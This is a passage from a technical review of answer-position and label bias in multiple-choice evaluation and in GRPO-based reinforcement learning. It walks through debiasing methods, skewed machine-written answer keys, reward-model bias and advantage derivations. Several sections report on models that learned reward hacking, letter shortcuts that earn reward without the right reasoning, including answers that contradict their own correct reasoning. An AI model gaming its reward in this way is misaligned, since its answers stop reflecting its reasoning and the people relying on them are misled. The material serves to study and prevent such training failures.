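The prior can't be observed directly, so PriDe estimates it by giving the model the same question several times with the options rotated. In the example, the four options are W, X, Y and Z, and the content belief favours X. The table shows the probability of each answer letter under each order.

| Order of options | A | B | C | D | Option chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W, X, Y, Z | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 | W |
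| X, Y, Z, W | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | X |
| Y, Z, W, X | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.35 | X |
| Z, W, X, Y | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.13 | X |
| Geometric mean | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | |

Each option appears once at each letter, so over the four orders the content helps every letter equally. Any difference that remains between the letters comes from the prior. Rescaling the geometric means to add up to 1 gives 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, which is the prior in the example. For n rotations, the general formula is

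$$P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{orders}} \log P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter} \mid \text{order})\right)$$

where the softmax turns the averaged logarithms back into probabilities that add up to 1. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

Rotating every four-option question would quadruple the computation a test needs. PriDe rotates only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the average prior from that sample to the rest. The estimates were stable for samples between 2% and 20%. With the same small amount of computation, PriDe removed more bias than averaging each answer over several option orders, and it usually raised accuracy. A prior estimated in one subject also worked reasonably well in others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

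PriDe assumes that reordering the options doesn't change the model's belief about their content. That would be false if early options set the standard for judging later ones, as in the theory of human satisficing. PriDe's prior also combines label bias and position bias, because the letters stay in alphabetical order while the options rotate.

### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on newer models, moving the correct answer between positions. The table shows the gap in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. The models answered without reasoning first.

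| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. The smallest model had by far the largest gaps in accuracy between positions, but the gaps didn't shrink steadily as models got larger. Without examples in the prompt, the gap for Qwen3-235B was almost twice that for Qwen3-8B, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. Adding examples can make the bias worse. With five examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

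The problem may also be larger in other languages than in English. In English, prompting models to think step by step reduced the gap for most of them. With such a prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

The results for small models are especially relevant because researchers often use small models in RLVR experiments such as Med-RLVR. Guo and colleagues measured the letter preferences of their Qwen and Llama models on ten-option questions before and after reward training. Training on two-option questions shifted the models' preferences towards A and B, while training on ten-option questions spread them more evenly across the letters.

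### Where models put the correct answer when they write questions

When language models write multiple-choice questions, they don't spread the correct answers evenly across positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write questions about five school subjects and a set of news articles, and had five models that accept images write questions about pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A when writing about school subjects or pictures. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Almost all the models used D too rarely. The Gemini pattern, unlike Llama's preference for A, resembles that of human question writers, who also avoid the ends of the list.

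The preference can also depend on the subject. Most models tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics, including some that favoured other letters in other subjects. A set of questions could therefore look balanced overall even if the correct answers within each subject tended to fall on a particular letter.

Tang and colleagues also asked the models to write questions without option letters. The table shows how often seven of the ten models put the correct answer first.

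| Model | With letters | Without letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Across all ten models, removing the letters multiplied the odds of the correct answer coming first by 1.76. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the only exception, and without letters it put 48.5% of its correct answers third. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, removing the letters usually made models less biased when they answered questions, so letters seem to have a different effect when a model writes questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that letters prompt a model to vary the position. Another possibility is that a model writing an unlabelled list starts with the answer it has in mind and then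 adds the distractors, but they did not test this.

A model may partly settle the position of the correct answer before it writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on models' activations during the question text, and the classifiers predicted that position better than chance. They then altered the activations of Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions whose correct answer had been A. The best setting moved about 22% of the answers to B, compared with 8–10% for random alterations of the same size. Some alterations also changed the question, in one case from the world's largest desert to the largest continent, so the position is not cleanly separate from the content.

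Asking the models to balance the correct answers spread them more evenly across the letters. This worked best for reasoning models, while smaller models still struggled. But a model that follows this instruction may repeat letters too rarely, a weakness that the Underdog strategy exploits in human tests. Shuffling the options with a program avoids this problem and doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

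### Skewed answer keys in machine-written datasets

When a language model writes multiple-choice questions, the correct answers can be spread very unevenly across the option positions. For *LegalBench.PT* (2025), Canaverde, Pires and colleagues collected 341 law exams from the University of Lisbon and had GPT-4o turn them into questions that a program can grade. In the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o strongly tended to make the second option correct.

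In *VietMed-MCQ*, Huynh, Dao and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write questions from textbooks on traditional Vietnamese medicine. The correct answer was A in 22.4% of the final 3,190 questions, B in 50.3%, C in 20.1% and D in 7.2%. The Llama models that Tang and colleagues tested had tended towards A, so a model's family does not reliably predict where it will place the correct answers.

The Vietnamese questions had also passed a quality check in which a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered each one from the source passage without seeing the key. The developers kept a question only if the two models agreed, which removed 269 of 3,459. Even if B was not the answer to any of those, it was the answer to about 46% of the original set, so the check did not create most of the skew. One medical expert and four students later accepted 94.2% of a sample of 500 questions. Neither check was likely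 to reveal the skew, because a question can pass both regardless of where its correct answer is.

Both teams shuffled the options, the first in the dataset itself and the second when testing models. Developers who generate training questions the same way will probably get a similarly skewed answer key unless they shuffle too. With the original Vietnamese key, a policy that always answered B would earn the accuracy reward on half the questions.

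Canaverde and colleagues found 18 questions whose options could not be shuffled freely because they included ones such as "none of the above" or "both a) and b)". They left a question unchanged if one of its options referred to another by letter. If the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", they kept it last and shuffled only the others.

Karch, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, tested models on machine-written questions. They asked each question four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time. This balances the correct letter within each question as well as across the whole set, but it requires four times as many answers as a single shuffle.

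### Position bias in reward models

A program that compares letters treats them all the same, so in RLVR any skew in the accuracy reward comes from the answer key. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF can add its own preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models that were close to the best available on a standard benchmark and an older one based on DeBERTa. They measured how often each model gave the correct answer the highest score when that answer was at A, B, C and D.

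They also tested questions that list the options in a sentence without letters, as in "The answer is either 12, 15, 18, or 20." In the table, the multiple-choice columns show the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. The sentence columns show the gap in accuracy between putting the correct answer first and last. All figures are in percentage points.

| Reward model | Maths, multiple choice | MMLU, multiple choice | Maths, sentence | MMLU, sentence |
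| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

Fein and colleagues summarise the multiple-choice deviations as 2 to 28%, although the lowest figure in their detailed results is 0.8. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first over the last. Label bias can't explain the gaps on questions written as sentences, because these contain no option letters. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark's rankings, had almost no bias on MMLU but a gap of 24.3 points on maths questions written as sentences. A reward model that looks unbiased on one kind of question may therefore be biased on another.

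Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding the directions in a reward model's activations that track the answer's position and subtracting them. On multiple-choice maths, this reduced DeBERTa's deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's essentially unchanged.

They did not train a policy with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias a policy would learn. Developers also rarely use reward models to score multiple-choice answers. The results for options listed in an ordinary sentence are probably more relevant to RLHF, because users often ask a model to choose between alternatives that way.

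## How a correct letter becomes a learning signal

RLVR rewards lucky guesses but also penalises failed ones, and over thousands of questions the rewards and penalties can cancel out. The policy learns a shortcut if the shortcut succeeds more often than its other responses to the same questions. If the shortcut succeeds equally often, rewarding it only adds noise to training.

### How often flawed reasoning earns a reward

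Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward into a sound part and a spurious part:

$$P(\text{reward}) = P(\text{correct letter} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{correct letter} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Here "sound" and "flawed" describe the reasoning, and the last product is the rate of spurious rewards. For a question with n options, they model the success rate of flawed reasoning as

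$$P(\text{correct letter} \mid \text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of random guessing. The term s is how often the policy picks the correct option for another bad reason, such as the distractors looking obviously wrong. Suppose a question has four options, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.7. Flawed reasoning then leads to the correct option 47.5% of the time (0.125 from guessing plus 0.35 from other bad reasons). If 60% of rollouts contain flawed reasoning, 28.5% of all rollouts earn a spurious reward. Adding options reduces the guessing term, and more tempting distractors reduce s.

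To measure the spurious rate, Guo and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge whether each response's answer and reasoning were correct, and people then checked its judgements.

| Change to the questions | Benchmark | Response pairs | Spurious rate before | Spurious rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From two options to ten | MMLU-Pro | 400 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
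| From original distractors to stronger ones | MedQA | 200 | 0.260 | 0.110 |

Both changes more than halved the rate. Going from two options to ten makes a blind guess five times less likely to succeed, but the spurious rate fell only by a factor of about 2.5. Flawed reasoning probably still led to the correct option more often than chance would, though the longer lists may also have produced more flawed reasoning. The judges could see only the written reasoning, so they might have passed responses in which the model picked the letter by a shortcut and then gave a plausible justification.

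### The weight of a rare correct answer

The spurious rate doesn't determine what the policy learns, because GRPO scores each rollout against its group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, examine what this does to lucky guesses. If a group has n₊ correct and n₋ wrong rollouts, the GRPO formula simplifies to

$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{n_-}{n_+}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{n_+}{n_-}}$$

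The size of the advantage therefore depends only on how many rollouts were correct. The table gives the values for groups of 16.

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of the positive advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |

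On a hard open-answer problem, a lone correct rollout is probably a rare success at reasoning, and a large weight helps the policy learn from it. On a four-option question, 16 blind guesses would produce four correct answers on average. A group of 16 with only one correct answer has done worse than chance, yet GRPO gives that answer almost four times the weight it gives a correct answer in a group where half are correct. Wang and colleagues call the part of this weight that comes from guessing the spurious advantage.

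They estimate its size by supposing that the policy reasons its way to the answer with probability p and otherwise guesses among k options. The share of correct answers that come from reasoning is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

With four options and p = 0.2, only half of the correct answers come from reasoning.

The figure of 3.87 overstates the problem. Only about 5% of groups of 16 blind guesses would contain exactly one correct answer. The positive advantages in such a group also add up to less than in an evenly split one, and the 15 wrong answers together receive a negative advantage of equal size.

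### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement called SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1 and every wrong rollout an advantage of −n₊/n₋. This is the same as multiplying every GRPO advantage in the group by √(n₊/n₋). SignBalance therefore gives less weight than GRPO does to questions the policy usually gets wrong and more to questions it usually gets right. But a rollout that guesses the correct answer to a question still gets the same credit as one that works it out.

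In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy on three multiple-choice tests and the average over all eight benchmarks. Dr. GRPO and DAPO are two other variants of GRPO.

| Method | MMLU maths | SAT-Math | AQuA | Average of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 52.9 | 65.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
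| Dr. GRPO | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| DAPO | 55.9 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| SignBalance | 54.1 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 36.6 |

SignBalance beat GRPO on all three multiple-choice tests, but DAPO matched or beat SignBalance on each of them and was 0.3 points behind it overall. As published, DAPO divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Dr. GRPO drops that division, so a lone correct rollout gets less than twice the weight of one in an evenly split group, but Dr. GRPO's average was no better than GRPO's. The large weight on rare correct answers is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between the methods.

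The tests may also be too small to separate the methods. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test has 64 questions. If so, SignBalance beat GRPO by four questions. Wang and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks, although SignBalance also stayed ahead of GRPO on the three tests for most of training. On MATH-500, which has open answers, SignBalance scored three points lower than GRPO. With a three-billion-parameter model and a different set of benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 43.8 and GRPO averaged 42.8.

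The training problems also differ from multiple-choice questions in that guesses rarely succeed. Wang and colleagues point out that 56% of the MATH problems have short answers, such as small integers, which a policy could guess. But a policy that always answered "2" would be right only 2.7% of the time. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so choosing among them at random would be right only about 2% of the time, not 20.6% as Wang and colleagues say.

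Wang and colleagues give two examples in which the GRPO-trained model worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. In one, it found that 18,107 is the largest factor of 54,321 other than 54,321 itself, then answered B, although 18,107 was option C. They interpret this as a shortcut the model learned from being rewarded for guessing letters. But the model had few chances to earn such rewards when training on MATH, so a model this small may have been bad at matching answers to letters from the start.

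### When training reinforces guessing

GRPO reinforces a way of answering on average only if it succeeds more often than the group as a whole. In a large group, the average advantage of a type of response is

$$\bar{A}_{\text{type}} = \frac{\text{success rate of that type} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a policy reasons in half of its rollouts and guesses blindly among four options in the other half. The table shows what happens to the guesses.

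| Success rate of reasoning | Success rate of guessing | Group mean | Average advantage of a guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 25% | 52.5% | −0.55 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 15% | 25% | 20% | +0.125 |

In the first row, each correct guess gets an advantage of about +0.95, but three guesses in four are wrong and get about −1.05 each, so training makes guessing less common. In the second row, guessing and reasoning do equally well, so the reward favours neither. In the third row, training favours guessing. This can happen when a policy has learned only part of the subject, and its reasoning leads to a plausible wrong option so often that it does worse than chance.

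The same ranking holds in small groups. The scaling applies one factor to the whole group, so whichever kind of response succeeds more often also gets the higher average advantage. A single group can still push the policy in the wrong direction, for example when three of its four guesses happen to be right, but this noise tends to cancel over many questions.

Elimination succeeds more often than blind guessing. A policy that correctly rules out two of four options and then guesses is right half the time. Training will favour elimination over blind guessing, and also over full reasoning on any question where full reasoning succeeds less than half the time.

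### A policy that cannot tell the options apart

A letter preference can also succeed more often than other guesses if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters, as they often are in machine-written datasets. A short calculation, rather than an experiment, gives the size of the effect in the extreme case where a policy learns nothing from the content of the options.

Suppose this policy chooses letter i with probability π_i on every question, and letter i is correct for a share q_i of the questions. A softmax turns one adjustable score per letter, called a logit, into these probabilities. Suppose also that every response has a valid format, that the trainer samples fresh rollouts for each small update, and that neither clipping nor a penalty for drifting from the original model affects the result.

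The policy's average reward is the sum of q_jπ_j over all the letters. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation, the average change in the logit of letter i is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\sum_j q_j\pi_j = \pi_i\left(q_i - \sum_j q_j\pi_j\right)$$

The sum in the brackets is the policy's current accuracy. A letter's logit therefore rises if always choosing that letter would score better than the policy does now.

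With a balanced key of four letters, every q_i is 0.25 and the accuracy is 25% whatever letters the policy prefers. The bracket is zero for every letter, so the reward neither creates a letter preference nor removes an existing one. If instead q = (0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23) and the policy starts with an even spread, the first update changes the logit of A by +0.015 and each of the others by −0.005, multiplied by the step size. A becomes more likely with each update until the policy always answers A. Its accuracy rises from 25% to 31% without it learning anything about the subject.

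Some experiments use unscaled advantages. Guo and colleagues, for example, sampled eight responses per question and compared each reward with the average of the other seven.

### What scaling does to a letter preference

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the result. When letter j is correct, a very large group has a success rate of π_j and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\pi_j(1-\pi_j)}$$

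Dividing by σ_j gives those questions a weight of 1/σ_j, so the average change in the logit of letter i becomes proportional to

$$\pi_i\left(\frac{q_i}{\sigma_i} - \sum_j \frac{q_j\pi_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

The policy stops changing when q_i/σ_i is the same for every letter. For the key above, this happens when the policy chooses A about 51% of the time and each of the other letters about 16% of the time. As A becomes more common, correct answers at B, C and D become rarer within their groups. GRPO's scaling magnifies rare lucky guesses, so it gives these answers more weight and limits the preference for A.

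This limit depends on the size of the group. A small group often contains no samples of a rare letter. If that letter is correct, every reward is zero and the question has no effect. Averaging the GRPO formula over all possible groups gives these results for the same key, starting from an even spread.

| Advantage | Rollouts per question | Final share of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscaled | Any number above one | 100% |
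| Scaled | 8 | 100% |
| Scaled | 16 | About 62% |
| Scaled | Very many | About 51% |

A stronger skew overcomes the scaling even in very large groups. The policy ends up always choosing the most common letter if the square of that letter's share of the answer key is greater than the sum of the squares of the other letters' shares. When the other three letters are equally common, this happens once the most common letter is correct on more than about 37% of questions. The original key of the Vietnamese medical dataset is well above this threshold, with B correct on 50.3% of questions.

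Two-option questions have no such protection. When the policy chooses A with probability π and B with probability 1 − π, the standard deviation is the same whichever is correct, so scaling by it doesn't favour the rarer letter. Any lasting skew in the answer key then leads the policy to always choose the more common answer. Similarly, if "yes" is correct more often than "no" in a yes/no dataset, a policy that can't judge the content would learn to always say yes.

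The choice of advantage matters even with a balanced key. The table shows the average change in the logits, before multiplying by the step size, for a policy that chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time, in very large groups.

| Advantage | Change for A | Change for each other letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward minus the mean | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | −0.028 | +0.009 |
| SignBalance | +0.025 | −0.008 |

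GRPO weakens the preference for A, while SignBalance strengthens it. SignBalance gives more weight to groups with many correct rollouts, and this policy has more of those groups when the answer is A. By this derivation, a method designed to reduce the influence of guessing could make a letter preference worse. Wang and colleagues trained on MATH, so they did not test this.

A real policy can already answer some questions correctly, and preferring one letter reduces its reward on those. The pressure towards the most common correct letter therefore comes mainly from questions on which the policy is uncertain. Even when the dataset is balanced, some batches won't be. If each of four letters is equally likely to be correct, A's share of a batch of 128 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. The resulting push favours different letters in different batches, unlike the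 push from a skewed answer key.

### Habits that grow under random rewards

The derivation leaves out clipping, which may strengthen habits even when the reward carries no information. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep the policy from moving too far, it typically clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has pushed a token's ratio past a limit, that rollout stops pushing it further in the same direction.

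In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its answer. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Random rewards didn't produce similar gains in Llama or OLMo models.

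Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but Shao and colleagues found that training with them made an existing behavior more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were correct 61% of the time, compared with 35% for responses without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

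The proposed explanation is that clipping limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, so unclipped updates don't push the policy in any consistent direction. With clipping, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 has a limit of 0.024. Clipping therefore blocks increases for rare tokens much sooner, which favours what the policy already tends to do.

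In support of this, random rewards raised both accuracy and the use of code when clipping was on, but gave no reliable improvement when it was off. But training without clipping was unstable, and some runs improved anyway. Shao and colleagues first presented the clipping explanation as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, they state more firmly that the clipping bias can amplify existing behaviours.

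Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a problem much closer to choosing a letter, in which a policy chose between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping or scaling, did not. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, GRPO improved the model's mathematics performance under one random seed and harmed it under another, so a gain from a single run is weak evidence of a general effect.

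Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the accuracy gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They also estimate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence against the original explanation than the improvements without clipping, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Over many steps, a small correction that always points the same way can outweigh much larger random ones.

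Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the policy more predictable. Random rewards steadily concentrated its probability on fewer responses with clipping, whereas its responses became more varied without it. They explain the accuracy gains by arguing that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already correct. They also saw a gain outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. *Mirage or Method?* likewise finds that such unusual results depend on whether the model is already strong at the task.

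Other researchers question whether the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* presents evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems before reinforcement learning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the original model could do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and says that training with random rewards activates them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from better prompting. Shao and colleagues, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points without training by making it begin with a sentence about using Python.

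These disputes are mostly about why mathematics scores rose. The finding that GRPO can strengthen an existing habit that earns no extra reward is more relevant to multiple-choice training. One such habit is a preference for A when the answer key is balanced, and Oertell and colleagues' two-action problem suggests that clipping could strengthen it. Scaling has the opposite effect, because all the rollouts for a question share the same correct letter and GRPO gives more weight to correct answers at rarely chosen letters. None of these random-reward experiments tested letter choices, so they don't establish which effect is stronger.

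## What training experiments show about position and number of options

The calculations in the previous section describe a policy that can't tell the options apart. In experiments, some models that can solve many of their training questions still learn to prefer a letter when the answer key is badly skewed. The number of options in the training questions also affects which letters the models choose.

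### Training with the correct answer always at A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested the most skewed answer key possible, in which the correct answer is always A. They turned school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset into four-option questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to write wrong options based on common mistakes. They made two versions of the 1,266 training questions, one with this key and one with shuffled options. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

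After training on the shuffled version, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and answered A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got 26% right and answered A 99% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% right and answered A 26% of the time after training on the shuffled version, but got 31% right and answered A 94% of the time after training with the correct answer always at A. Always answering A would get about a quarter of the test questions right, so by this measure both models had lost nearly all their ability after the always-A training.

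The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and showed little preference for A, probably in part because they could already solve most of the problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout is correct, so it does little to push a capable model towards A. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B was also good at these problems and still learned the shortcut.

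The training schedule probably made the shortcut of answering A easier to learn. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, answered before reasoning in the second, and reasoned before answering in the third. A model that can't write out its working before answering gets many more maths problems wrong, so answering A would have raised its reward sharply in the first two stages. The effect might be weaker in models that reason first from the start of training.

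Some of the models that always answered A could still do the maths. One test question asks how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. The trained Qwen2.5-3B works out that C costs $11 and B costs $9, writes that the difference is $2, and then answers A, which is 3, instead of the correct option, D.

Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure how often correct reasoning led to a wrong option. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer even though the chosen option was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which correct reasoning led to a wrong option.

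| Model | Program, shuffled key | Program, key always A | Judge, shuffled key | Judge, key always A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so the true rate is uncertain. The program would miss a response that reached the right number and then mentioned another one, while the judge might count too many responses. Even the lower figure is well above the rate with a shuffled key. A model that always answered A would get about 75% of these questions wrong, so if the judge is right, most of Qwen2.5-3B's errors followed correct reasoning.

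In some models the habit spread to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on the shuffled version. Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The 1.5B model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when it was option B, which shows that it was following the letter or position rather than the content. This was a single prompt, however, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

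Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. Qwen2.5-3B's answers stopped contradicting its reasoning, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers still did so on 17.8% of questions by the program's count. In two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. GRPO may slow recovery. If a policy answers A 99% of the time and the trainer samples eight rollouts per question, about 92% of groups will contain only A answers, and those groups provide no signal for the policy to prefer another letter.

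Developers are unlikely to put every correct answer at A by accident, but milder skews are common, and the derivation in the previous section suggests they can have a similar effect on questions a policy can't solve. Classification tasks, where some labels are naturally more common than others, provide some evidence. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that a variant of GRPO over-predicted the most common class on MIMIC, a dataset of hospital records, when the training batches did not balance the classes. The parallel is only partial because class labels have meanings, unlike option letters.

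### Changing the number of options

A model can also learn habits from the length of the option list. Guo and colleagues split 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro into 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and a random selection of the distractors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version separately and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shortest and longest lists.

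| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Each model did best on two-option questions after two-option training and best on ten-option questions after ten-option training. Llama also scored highest on the four-, six- and eight-option tests when it had been trained on the same number of options, but some of the differences were tiny. On the four-option test, the version trained on four options scored 0.17 points higher than the one trained on ten, a difference of about two questions.

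Qwen2 doesn't follow the pattern as closely. Training on four options gave the best score on the six-option test, and training on ten gave the best score on the eight-option test. The model trained on eight options did worse than the model trained on ten on all five tests, including the eight-option test. A mismatch in the number of options can't explain that, so differences of a point or two may be chance variation between training runs.

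The large gaps at the two extremes are more informative. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes fitted to the number of choices it saw in training. If two-option training simply taught less, because a blind guess earns the reward half the time, the models trained on two options should do worse on every test, but they do best on two-option questions.

To test this, they cut the training questions to two options and had the model being trained write eight new distractors for each question. On the ten-option test, Qwen2's accuracy rose from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above the result with the original distractors. Llama's rose from 52.44% to 56.12%, which closed about 60% of the gap. List length seems to matter even when the extra options contain no new human knowledge. But longer lists also make lucky guesses rarer, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with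 the format.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that training with too many options generally does less harm than training with too few, though they note that this depends on the model. In raw accuracy, this is true of Llama but not of Qwen2. Training on two options lowered Llama's accuracy on the ten-option test by 6.2 points, while training on ten lowered its accuracy on the two-option test by 3.3 points. For Qwen2, the losses were 3.4 and 8.9 points. Guo and colleagues base their conclusion on standardised scores, which divide each difference by the spread of the five models' results on that test. Qwen2's results varied about three times as much on two-option questions as on ten-option ones, so its 8.9-point loss is smaller than its 3.4-point loss after standardisation.

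A replication with the larger Qwen2.5-14B includes the untrained model, which helps to show whether mismatched training does harm or merely fails to help.

| Qwen2.5-14B | 2-option test | 10-option test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 81.88 | 62.63 |
| Trained on 2 options | 86.13 | 62.92 |
| Trained on 10 options | 83.79 | 67.94 |

Training on two-option questions improved accuracy by 4.3 points on two-option questions but by only 0.3 on ten-option ones. Training on ten-option questions carried over better, improving accuracy on two-option questions by 1.9 points.

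### Which letters the trained models choose

Guo and colleagues also looked at which letters the models picked. They rearranged the ten-option test questions so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often. They sampled eight responses to each question from three versions of each model: the original, the one trained on two options and the one trained on ten. A model that answered every question correctly would choose each letter 10% of the time.

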